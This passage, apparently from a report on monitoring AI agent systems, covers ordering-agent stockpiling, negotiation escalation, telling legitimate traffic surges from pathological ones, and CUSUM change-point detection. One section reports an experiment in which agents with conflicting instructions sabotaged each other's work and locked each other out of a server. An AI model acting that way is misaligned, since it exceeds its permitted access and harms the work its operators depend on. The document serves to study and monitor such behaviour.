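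*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) reports the largest ratios, from tests of three small models in a 12-period game with fixed prices. Averaged over three demand sequences, order variance was 7 to 25 times demand variance at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. The 179 came from games in which a fire stopped the supplier's production. But a standard textbook ordering rule reached 41 at the supplier without the fire and 120 with it, so a high ratio doesn't show that an agent is malfunctioning. Much of the agents' variation came from ordering nothing for several periods and then ordering a lot. Repeating a game with the same demand changed one supplier's ratio from 8 to 134, so the differences between models are unreliable.

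*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested stockpiling directly, in a four-company supply chain whose importer received goods through a port. Six days before a possible three-day port closure, all four companies learned that it had a 50 percent chance of happening, and an update later changed this to 70 or 30 percent. The benchmark importer ordered enough to cover its expected loss, as in the strike example. The table compares the models when the update raised the chance to 70 percent. The variance ratios are from runs in which the port then closed, while the costs are averages over all outcomes.

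| | Extra orders, relative to the benchmark | Importer's variance ratio | Change in expected cost due to the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1.38 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | Below 1 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | Below 1 | +26 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | Below 1 | +62 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.47 | +169 |

Each chain normally cost between about 600 and 1,050. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, since each model faced only ten demand sequences. The variance ratio would have been a poor alarm because it was above 1 for the sensible benchmark and below 1 for Opus, which ordered over three times as much extra stock.

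Warnings about drug shortages could have a similar effect. In *ShortageSim* (Joo et al., 2025), a simulated drug supply chain, alerts issued before a confirmed shortage more than doubled stockpiling but hardly changed total supply.

### How long agents negotiate and how often they fail

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller bargained for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a payment. In their main comparison of nine models, agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and took 2.98 rounds on average, while game theory predicts 1.25. The most capable models took longer than the least capable (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and captured more of the available value. An alarm based on length would therefore have flagged the better negotiators more often.

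Agreement isn't proof of success either. With the least capable models, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. Conversely, *TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes cases where no deal could satisfy both sides, so walking away is correct.

Negotiations failed much more often in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026). Two agents, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers, had five rounds to divide road space. They agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials. The researchers recorded escalation whenever one agent pressured or dismissed the other and the other responded by raising its claim. Escalation occurred in all 330 failed negotiations but in only 2.7 percent of the successful ones (about 20).

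By those figures, 94 percent of the negotiations with escalation failed. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because higher claims are harder to reconcile. Failed negotiations also always lasted all five rounds, which gave escalation more chances to occur. The study doesn't establish how early an operator could have predicted the failures.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic studied escalation outside bargaining in August 2026. Researchers told three agents running on the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, the agents didn't know about each other. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

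The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own with increasingly aggressive methods, and each countermeasure looked like further evidence of hostility. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to stop.
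- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Some truces with Mythos models came after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. Agents that reached a truce often recognized that the others had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

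A company can't predict from these percentages how often its own agents will fight. Anthropic created a conflict in every episode, so it measured how often agents escalate after receiving incompatible instructions, but not how often they receive them. Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a month and half of such conflicts escalate. If one task in 1,000 creates a conflict, the company will have 50 escalations a month. If one in 100,000 does, it will have one every two months. Anthropic writes that behavior it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment, but doesn't report how many cases it saw. The agents also had enough control over the server to lock each other out, which many companies would not allow.

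### Five indicators and two legitimate cases

These experiments suggest five indicators for an operator to test. The table applies them to a long but productive contract negotiation and to a real shortage in which buyers order sensibly.

| Indicator | Long, productive negotiation | Real shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds without a changed offer | Low if it covers every term, but possibly high for price alone | Possibly high, because a supplier without stock has nothing new to offer |
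| Reversals of the other side's action | A few, when the agents trade one term for another | Low, if it excludes changes prompted by news |
| Growing size of response | Absent, because the gap narrows or holds | Present at first, as buyers replace missing goods |
| Cancelled orders | None, because nobody has ordered yet | Some, when a buyer has ordered from two suppliers as a precaution |
| Variance ratio | Can't be calculated | Often above 1 |

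Counting **rounds without a changed offer** detects a stalemate but not escalation, because offers keep changing as agents escalate. The count should also exclude rounds in which an agent failed to answer. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), software recorded a forfeit after three failed calls to a model, and most of the failed calls had timed out after about 90 seconds. Amar had a similar problem when the game treated failed calls as decisions to order nothing, which inflated the variance ratio.

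**Reversals** already trigger warnings in some software. Config Sync, a Google tool that keeps cloud systems matched to a stored configuration, reports a possible "controller fight" when it has to update the same item too often. The sample warning in Google Cloud's *controller fights* is for about six updates a minute, while the glove agents make only two. False alarms also occur. According to Google Cloud's *Config Sync known issues*, the tool can appear to be fighting itself if someone writes a default value into the stored configuration. A fall in reversals isn't always good news, because they also stop when one agent locks the others out.

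**Growing response size** most closely matches the definition of escalation. For prices, an operator can track the gap between offers. The operator could rank actions that have no natural size, for example from undoing a change, to blocking further changes, to removing access, and raise an alarm when agents keep moving up the scale. In a shortage, the operator can compare the increase in an order with the amount missing from the last delivery. A hospital that needed 100 boxes and received 75 has reason to order 125 next time, but not 200.

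**Cancelled orders** can show that buyers ordered more than they needed, but usually only after the shortage has eased. This indicator would have stayed at zero in the typhoon experiment, where agents couldn't cancel anything.

The variance ratio depends heavily on the length of the period. If a hospital uses 100 boxes every day and orders 700 every Monday, its daily use has no variance, so the daily ratio is infinite. Its weekly orders and weekly use are identical. Any company can calculate the ratio for its own step by comparing the orders it places with those it receives. In the glove example, the distributor's own ratio is about 3.1.

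Comparing extra orders with the expected loss works better for stockpiling than the variance ratio does, but it would have ranked Opus as worse than Sonnet, even though Sonnet's losses were much larger. Joo and colleagues found that Sonnet's agents largely ignored goods already on the way, so they kept ordering during the closure. An operator can test for this before an emergency by checking whether an agent orders less when more of its earlier orders are still in transit.

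## Telling a legitimate surge from a pathological one

In a real shortage, agents that buy sensibly also send more orders than usual, so an operator who blocks every spike will sometimes cut off hospitals that need gloves. A surge is legitimate if it comes from real demand outside the system and leads to completed work, and pathological if it has no real demand behind it or produces few results. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with requests to keep others from using it, comes from outside but reflects no real demand. A loop between agents comes from inside and completes nothing. Real customers can also overwhelm a service until it answers nobody. That surge is pathological, but the demand is legitimate, so the operator should add capacity or delay some requests instead of treating the customers as attackers.

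### Sudden crowds and attacks on websites

*Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) compared server logs from two sudden crowds with seven logs of attacks. One crowd was playing along with a television show on the show's website, and the other was looking for the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. Two of the attack logs recorded password guessing, and five recorded Code Red, the worm described earlier.

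The size of a surge didn't show whether it was legitimate. The television site received 6,719 requests a second at its peak, while a typical password-guessing machine sent 600 to 1,000 a minute, or at most 17 a second. The speed of the rise didn't help either, because requests to the election site reached half their peak within 40 seconds, while those to the television site took over an hour to peak. Three other signs were better at distinguishing legitimate surges from pathological ones.

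| | Sudden crowds | Password guessing | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client groups that had visited before | 43% (television) and 83% (election) | Very few | 0 to 14% |
| Requests per client | Fell during the surge | 600 to 1,000 a minute | Steady at 3 or 6 a minute |
| Files requested | Thousands, a few of them very popular | Mostly three | One |

A client group is all the addresses on one network, such as a university's. Grouping matters because few individual visitors had come before, even in the legitimate crowds. But a few large networks sent most of the legitimate requests, and somebody on those networks had usually visited already. Code Red infected machines scattered across the internet. Each client sent fewer requests during the legitimate crowds, probably because the busy server answered slowly and people, unlike the attack programs, waited for a page before they clicked again.

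Jung and colleagues add in their talk slides that 61 percent of the television site's documents and 82 percent of the election site's drew requests only during the surge. In a legitimate surge, then, it is normal for visitors to request documents that no one requested before.

Jung and colleagues recommend that an overloaded server drop requests from unfamiliar groups and from clients with abnormal request rates. They acknowledge that this is unfair to visitors from small networks. It would also work badly for a product launch, which is supposed to attract new customers.

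Two crowds are little evidence for a general rule. *Going Viral* (Wendell and Freedman), a later study of thousands of crowds, noted that earlier publications offered only a few anecdotes about single servers. Attackers also adapted. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) described attacks in which tens of thousands of hijacked machines imitated ordinary browsing. With that many machines, each can keep its request rate low.

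### How surges in video views rise and fall

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, looked for the cause of a surge in its shape over time. They analyzed eight months of views for nearly 5 million YouTube videos with a Hawkes process, in which each view raises the rate of later ones. Their kernel, which describes how long people take to watch a video after hearing about it, fades slowly:

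$$\phi(t) \propto \frac{1}{t^{1+\theta}}, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1$$

After a peak at time t_c, the number of views should then decline as

$$A(t) \propto \frac{1}{(t - t_c)^{p}}$$

The exponent p depends on what caused the peak and on n, the branching ratio of the views. The table uses θ = 0.4, which fitted the data best.

| Class | Before the peak | p | Views 10 days after the peak, relative to 1 day after | Peak day's share of all views |
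|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, n below 1 | Little build-up | 1 + θ = 1.4 | 4% | 80% or more |
| Outside shock, n near 1 | Little build-up | 1 − θ = 0.6 | 25% | 20 to 80% |
| Internal spread, n near 1 | Gradual build-up | 1 − 2θ = 0.2 | 63% | 20% or less |

The decline is slower when n is near 1 because viewers prompt others to watch, who then prompt still others. A fourth class, internal activity with n below 1, produces only random fluctuations. About 90 percent of the videos had little activity or fitted a purely random process. The other 10 percent, about 500,000 videos, had bursts that Crane and Sornette say follow the other three patterns.

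They sorted these bursts by the peak day's share of views and then measured how fast each declined. The most common exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, as the model predicts. Videos with slow declines also had much more build-up, even though build-up was not used to sort them. Size would also have been a poor guide, since videos in the internal-spread group averaged only about twice as many views as those in the fastest-declining group.

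The patterns are less reliable for a single video. In *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, Mitchell and Cates (2009) simulated surges from outside shocks and could separate the two classes perfectly by the peak's share of views. But the exponents of real videos varied far more than the simulated ones, so the model leaves out something important. *Self-organization on social media* (2014) calls the cut-offs for the peak's share arbitrary, although Crane and Sornette report that changing them made little difference.

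The decline comes too late to serve as an alarm. An operator can't measure it until the peak has passed, and can't calculate the peak's share of the total until the total is known. Early measurements are also misleading. Mitchell and Cates found that a surge with n below 1 at first declines slowly, as if n were near 1, and does so for longer the closer n is to 1. If n is above 1, activity doesn't decline at all until something stops it.

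The build-up to a surge is visible earlier than the decline after it. *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks* sorted surges in book sales by how sales had grown before the peak, and the declines afterward matched those predicted for each class. But outside causes can also produce a build-up. Crane and Sornette attribute the rise in searches before a Harry Potter film's release to word of mouth, yet the studio was probably advertising more heavily in the same weeks.

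### When calls triple after a launch

Operators of AI agents can often look at causes and results directly instead of inferring them from a curve. Suppose a supplier launches a new glove, and calls to its ordering service rise from 1,000 a minute to 3,000. The table gives four possible explanations. All figures are per minute except those in the last row.

| | Before the launch | New customers | Same customers ordering more | Same agents calling each other | Agents creating helper agents |
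|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Agents making calls | 200 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Calls per agent | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Customer requests that started a chain of calls | 100 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Completed orders | 100 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Calls per completed order | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The number of sources doesn't reliably distinguish a legitimate surge from a pathological one. It separates a surge from new customers from one caused by agents calling each other in a loop, but loyal customers who order more produce the same source counts as a loop, and helper agents produce the same counts as new customers. An operator can classify all four cases correctly using completed orders and the origin of each chain.

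The branching ratio, n, would hardly reveal the problem. If the customer's request counts as an event, the average chain grows from 11 events before the launch to 31 when agents call each other, which raises n only from 0.91 to 0.97. This doesn't meet the definition of runaway, but two-thirds of the calls achieve nothing.

To find where chains of calls started, the operator needs logs that link each call to the one that prompted it, but tracing a sample of calls may be enough. Normally, no chain goes far beyond its tenth call. If the operator traces 50 random calls and about 33 of them come after the tenth call in their chains, new customers don't explain the surge.

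A legitimate surge can look pathological at first because completions lag behind requests. On January 20, 2026, a shift in scheduled jobs overloaded part of GitHub's system for running automated tasks. According to GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026), about 23 percent of runs were affected at the peak, with an average delay of 11 minutes, but all the jobs finished. Judging the surge by its completions after five minutes would have been too pessimistic. It's fairer to compare completions with the requests that arrived one normal processing time earlier, and to allow extra time if the queue is long.

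### An announcement, a cancelled flight and a clock

The test of origin fails when an outside event starts a surge that then sustains itself. Suppose a supplier recalls a batch of gloves and 1,000 agents each send a question in the first minute. If half of all questions prompt a follow-up a minute later, only about 31 arrive in the sixth minute. If every question prompts exactly one follow-up, 1,000 arrive every minute for as long as the agents run. Both cases look the same in the first minute, and in both, every chain of questions began with the recall, so the operator has to count new chains separately from continuing ones. Once the news has reached everyone, few new chains begin, and traffic that stays high must come from the old ones. Agents often answer within seconds or minutes, so the operator can tell the two cases apart much sooner than with video viewers.

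Agents that run on one model and react to the same news can look like attackers. After a cancelled flight, the 300 travelers' agents described earlier may send nearly identical requests for the same page within a second, many from networks the airline has never seen. But each request belongs to a different traveler, which the airline can check against its passenger list, an independent count of real demand. If the next flight had only 120 free seats, 180 legitimate requests would fail, so completions would be misleading. The airline can learn more from what those 180 agents do next. If they report back to their travelers, the surge ends, but if they keep asking, it can turn into the retry overload described earlier.

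Scheduled tasks cause surges because people tend to set them for round times. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* notes that developers commonly choose midnight or the full hour, and its syntax spreads the start times automatically. Anthropic shifts the times of scheduled tasks in Claude Code for the same reason. An operator can easily recognize a spike that occurs at nine o'clock every weekday by comparing it with activity at nine on earlier weekdays, which is a better baseline than an average over the whole day. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that more than half of early posts on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, fell within the same six hours of the day.

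However, a timer can start a task that nobody needs. Flux, an agent in an earlier experiment, created a job to check for messages indefinitely. Because a timer started each run, the job would look like outside activity in a log. For scheduled work, the operator therefore also has to check whether anyone uses the results. Spreading out the start times is another useful test. If 500 tasks that started together are spread over an hour and the peak disappears, the shared schedule caused it, whereas a loop between agents would continue.

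### Agent traffic in 2025 and 2026

Human traffic still surges much as it did in 2002. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that readers converged on one Wikipedia article when the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV on May 8, 2025. But bots visit any page, including unpopular ones that the site's caches are less likely to hold. They accounted for 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve.

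This weakens the test of requested files. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, Wildani and Ahmad report similar behavior at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. AI crawlers, which collect pages for training models or answering questions, often scan whole sites instead of concentrating on popular pages. This pattern resembles neither the human crowds nor the attacks of 2002. Wildani and Ahmad also modeled agents that repeatedly refine a search. In the model, 70 to 100 percent of requests went to new pages, but they did not measure this share in real traffic.

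Familiar sources are also harder to recognize. Wildani and Ahmad note that several copies of one crawler can each look like a new visitor. Grouping visitors by network may not help, because a customer's agent and an attacker's program could rent machines from the same cloud company and so belong to the same familiar group. Bots cluster in data centers, and Virginia, which has many data centers, produces 27 percent of US bot traffic, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

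The request rate from each source can stay normal while total traffic becomes unmanageable. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a nonprofit that publishes water-quality data for New York State. AI bots made up an estimated 80 to 95 percent of its traffic and slowed the site for human visitors, even though each bot stayed within the permitted rate.

Newer methods classify visitors by how they use a page. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write forum posts on a test website. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the students and from each other. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reached 100 percent accuracy in distinguishing agents, crawlers and people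 by combining these signs with request timing and network data. Both studies tested a few agents under controlled conditions, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

Even a perfect detector of machine traffic would not show whether a surge is legitimate. An agent that books a flight for a customer represents real demand, and Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* puts the non-human share of internet traffic above half. Blocking a surge because machines produced it would turn away many legitimate requests.

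Moltbook offers some evidence on the shape of surges among agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found that the growth in a post's comments slowed as the post aged, roughly as researchers had observed on Twitter. (The study measured growth relative to the comments already present, so its exponent isn't comparable with Crane and Sornette's.) Discussions became wider as they grew, but hardly deeper, because most agents replied to the original post rather than to other comments.

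The same study removed posts that spam bots had flooded. It flagged a post if it had fewer than one distinct author for every five comments, or if fewer than half of its comments had unique text. The tests flagged only 0.8 percent of posts, but those posts held about half of all comments. Leaving them out lowers the crude estimate of n for the site from 0.82, the figure given earlier, to about 0.70. On its own, the author test would flag any conversation between two agents once it reached 11 comments, even a productive one.

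Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out who started the viral topics on Moltbook. Agents there normally wake at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A value below 0.5 suggested a schedule, and one above 1 suggested that a person was prompting the agent. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to measure, 15 percent scored below 0.5 and 55 percent scored above 1. Li found signs of human involvement at the origin of four of six viral topics.

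Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of a person, because an agent that reacts to unpredictable events would also post irregularly. Regular timing also doesn't show that the activity is useful. The glove agents revise their order exactly every 30 seconds, which gives them a value of zero, so the method would correctly classify them as running without human prompting, but it couldn't detect that they were making no progress.

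Agent traffic may still follow human demand to some extent. Akamai, another company that delivers websites, saw agent traffic fall in nearly every industry after Cyber Week 2025, the shopping period around Black Friday. But the long-term trend is steeply upward. The security firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 percent in a year (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, such traffic doubles about every 58 days, so ordinary traffic today would look like a surge against a baseline from two months ago.

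## Detecting a change in rate: speed against false alarms

Even an up-to-date baseline is useful only if an alarm follows soon after traffic departs from it. A change point is the moment when the statistical behavior of a measured series changes, for example when a group of agents that normally sends 100 messages a minute starts sending 120. An operator can't observe that moment directly because the counts vary by chance before and after it.

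Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm that reports it. The time between false alarms is how long a detector runs, on average, before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Making a detector more sensitive shortens both, so faster detection brings more false alarms. Because false alarms come at nearly random times, a detector that averages one week between them has about a 63 percent chance of raising at least one in a given week. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes stricter criteria, which limit the probability of any false alarm over a chosen period or over the monitor's whole life.

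Detecting a change in rate is different from flagging single unusual values. If agents send 100 messages a minute on average, independently of each other, most minutes have between 80 and 120 messages. One minute with 120 messages means little, but 20 in a row almost certainly mean the rate has risen. A single minute with 160 messages is very unusual, but it isn't a lasting change if the next minute is normal.

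A Shewhart chart tests each minute separately. To limit false alarms to about one a week in this example, its threshold would have to be 140 messages a minute. After a lasting rise to 120, only about 4 percent of minutes would reach that threshold, so the alarm would take 25 minutes on average. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a chart loses information because it ignores past observations.

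### Page's CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a method in 1954 that keeps this information. It is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and for message counts it works as follows:

1. Choose the normal rate and the rate to detect, here 100 and 120 messages a minute.
2. Each minute, calculate how much better the higher rate explains the count than the normal rate does. The measure is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the count's probability at 120 divided by its probability at 100.
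3. Add the result to a running score. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the evidence from a minute with x messages and the score W after minute t are

$$\ell(x) = x\ln\frac{120}{100} - 20 \approx 0.182\,x - 20, \qquad W_t = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\bigr)$$

A minute with 110 or more messages raises the score, and a minute with fewer lowers it. The reset to zero keeps months of normal traffic from building up a large negative score that a real change would first have to cancel.

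The threshold is the natural logarithm of the desired time between false alarms, in minutes. For one week, or 10,080 minutes, the threshold is ln(10,080), or about 9.2. Suppose the rate has just risen to 120.

| Minute after the rise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 118 | 125 | 109 | 127 | 122 |
| Evidence | 1.5 | 2.8 | −0.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Score | 1.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

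The alarm sounds in the fifth minute, although no count has come near 140. The threshold is also conservative, since it guarantees an average of at least a week between false alarms and the true average here is probably several weeks.

### How long detection has to take

At 120 messages a minute, the average evidence per minute is 120 ln(1.2) − 20, or about 1.88 natural-log units. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that the song experiment used to compare recommendations. When false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately

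$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{time between false alarms})}{\text{evidence per minute}} = \frac{9.2}{1.88} \approx 4.9 \text{ minutes}$$

The delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so allowing one false alarm a year instead of one a week lengthens it only from about 5 minutes to 7. Small changes take much longer to detect. A rise to 105 messages gives only 0.12 units a minute, so even a detector designed for it would need about 75 minutes.

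These figures assume that messages are independent, that the normal rate is constant and known, and that the rate jumps to 120 and stays there. A runaway may instead keep growing. Suppose a loop adds one message to the usual 100 in its first minute and doubles its output every minute. The same detector would raise the alarm in the seventh minute, when the loop is sending 64 messages a minute. If the operator then took ten minutes to act, the loop would reach about 65,000 a minute. If the rate had jumped to 120 and stayed there, those ten minutes would have added only 200 extra messages. For activity that doubles this fast, the operator's response time matters more than a minute or two of detection delay, and a growth-trend detector like the one designed for worms may work better.

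In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that no detector can do much better than CUSUM under these assumptions. He compared all detectors with at least a given average time between false alarms, using each one's average delay when the change comes at the least favorable moment after the least favorable earlier data. As false alarms become very rare, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible approaches one. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for the problem in this form. According to Xie and colleagues, later work proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate.

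CUSUM takes longest to detect a change that begins when its score is zero, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) calls measuring delay by this worst case somewhat pessimistic. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting time instead of using only the most likely one. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that this procedure is optimal for changes that come long after monitoring starts, which is probably the usual situation for an operator of agents. But the two methods' delays differ little when false alarms are rare, and both methods depend on assumptions that agent traffic violates.

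### What goes wrong with agent traffic

Daily cycles change the normal rate. If traffic rises from 100 to 120 messages a minute at nine every working day, the detector will sound a false alarm at about five past. Comparing each count with counts from the same time in earlier weeks avoids this, but it requires several weeks of history.

Agents also answer each other, so messages arrive in clusters. If the branching ratio n is 0.5 and replies come within seconds, the variance of the count per minute is four times its mean. A detector that still used a threshold of 9.2 would then raise a false alarm about once an hour. The operator can instead set the threshold by running the detector on records of healthy traffic and counting its alarms.

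The size of the change is usually unknown too. If the rate rises permanently to 105 and the detector is tuned to a rise to 120, the average evidence is −0.86 a minute. The score keeps falling back to zero, and the detector will probably miss the change for a very long time. Running several CUSUMs tuned to increases of different sizes would reduce this problem but require a slightly higher threshold.

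Even then, a small loop like the glove agents' two messages a minute can go unnoticed in a large total, so an operator has good reason to track each order, pair of agents or service separately.

With 10,000 such series and one false alarm a week from each, the operator would receive about one false alarm a minute. To get back to one a week in total, the operator would have to raise each detector's threshold to ln(10,080 × 10,000), or 18.4. In theory this only doubles the delay, to about 10 minutes. But each detector could then raise a false alarm only once in about 190 years, and no operator has enough data to check whether the Poisson model is accurate for events that rare. The series also share causes, so a single outage could set off thousands of detectors at once, and the operator would have to recognize those alarms as one event.

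Testing a single series repeatedly creates the same problem more slowly. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) calculates that a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each week has a 93 percent chance of raising at least one in a year. It recommends cumulative methods such as CUSUM for this reason, and because a gradual change may never look large from one week to the next.

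### Baselines that shift with the model

An update to the underlying model can change how often agents write, how long their messages are and how readily they retry. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. At one provider, Fireworks, it detected changes at a rate of about 2.2 per service per year. At that rate, a company whose agents used five services could expect a change roughly once a month.

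Suppose an update makes agents send slightly more messages, so normal traffic rises from 100 to 120 a minute. CUSUM correctly reports a change, but there is no runaway behavior. If the operator resets the score without changing the baseline, the alarm will sound again about five minutes later.

The opposite problem occurs if an operator watches only errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in March 2023 developers noticed changes in GPT-4's coding style and instruction following, though no update had been announced and no monitoring alert had fired. It estimates that such changes take between a day and several weeks to detect.

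An operator can check for model updates separately from the traffic. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends a very short prompt and records the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. If those probabilities shift in the same hour that message volume jumps, a model update is the first thing to investigate. Finding an update wouldn't rule out runaway behavior, though, because the update might itself have pushed n above 1.

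Bayesian online change-point detection relearns the baseline automatically. It keeps a probability for each possible length of time since the last change. When a new count arrives, it predicts that count for each length, using only the data since the supposed change. It then raises the probabilities of the lengths whose predictions were accurate and lowers the others. It also reserves a small probability for a change in the current minute. If an operator expects one change a week, that probability is 1 in 10,080. Five minutes averaging 120 messages each are about 12,000 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, which brings the odds of a change to roughly even. A method that must also learn the new rate will need somewhat longer.

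After the update, this method would raise one alarm and then treat 120 as normal. Because it adapts to new levels, it can also miss a slow runaway. Traffic that grows by 1 percent a day doubles in 70 days without an obvious change point, so the operator still needs a fixed reference, such as a ceiling or a record from a period known to be healthy.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM detector for networks of agents, with a threshold that adjusts to keep false alarms at a chosen rate. As printed, its formula raises the threshold after every step without an alarm, so the detector would eventually stop raising alarms. Raising the threshold after alarms and lowering it otherwise would achieve the stated aim, but a long runaway would then gradually raise it too.

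### Results on operational data

Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues tested 25 detection methods, including CUSUM and the Bayesian method, on measurements of software speed from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser (*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, 2026). Eleven Mozilla engineers had marked the changes in 174 series of these measurements.

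Mozilla's existing detector compares averages before and after each version of the software. It found 57.7 percent of the changes, and 99.2 percent of its detections were correct. Many alternatives that analyze the whole series at once, or compare the periods before and after each version, found more changes but were wrong more often. Requiring several methods to agree worked best, raising the F1 score, which combines the share of changes found with the share of detections that are correct, by 11 percent.

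The figure of 99.2 percent is probably too high. In a year of actual use, Mozilla's engineers judged 12.5 percent of groups of alerts false and left 31.2 percent undecided, so about 18 percent of the groups they resolved were false. The benchmark also credits every detector with one correct detection at the start of each series, and counts a detection as correct if at least one engineer marked the change. The engineers often disagreed, and for 22 percent of the changes they marked, no one else who looked at the same series agreed.

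*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on 1,500 time series from MongoDB, SAP and Oracle's GraalVM software, which 14 experts had labeled. Accuracy varied considerably between the systems, and ideal tuning raised the F1 score by 28 percent on average. An operator of agents should therefore expect to tune a detector on labeled examples from the same system, but a new system won't have any.

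Neither benchmark shows how fast a detector would catch a runaway. Mozilla runs performance tests in one of its main projects every four hours, and the benchmark accepts a detection within five measurements of the marked change. An alarm could therefore come 20 hours late and still count as correct.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

Even a perfect detector of this kind can raise an alarm only after the change. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued that many systems show signs before they reach a tipping point, the threshold beyond which they shift abruptly to a different state. Their examples include lakes, climates and financial markets.

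A stable system returns to normal after a small disturbance because some force pulls it back. As the system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, that force weakens toward zero and recovery takes longer, as it did for the service running close to its capacity.

Slow recovery should also be visible without a deliberate test. Let y be the system's distance from its normal level and a the fraction of that distance that remains at the next measurement. With random shocks of standard deviation σ,

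$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{variance of } y = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

where ε is random noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between one measurement and the next, called lag-1 autocorrelation, is a itself. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ². At 0.99 it is about 50σ². So an operator could watch for rising variance and stronger autocorrelation in, say, the number of unanswered messages.

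Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight abrupt climate shifts it examined. They also list ways such signs can fail. An outside shock can push a system past its threshold without any gradual approach, and the size of ordinary disturbances can change for unrelated reasons. Even a real warning doesn't show when the shift will happen.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, object to testing the signs on historical collapses. Researchers chose those cases because a collapse had occurred, but some systems collapse by chance without having become less stable. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under constant conditions and selected the 266 runs in which it died out. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more before these collapses than in a random sample of runs. A chance collapse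 requires a series of unlucky changes in the same direction, which makes successive measurements more alike and spreads them further from the average.

This resembles the mistake of estimating n only from large cascades. The remedy is to examine repeated runs, including those that didn't collapse. A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point found no false trend in any of the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings don't consider it immune to the bias. In another paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they note that variance can rise when no transition is approaching and that some sudden transitions occur without warning signs.

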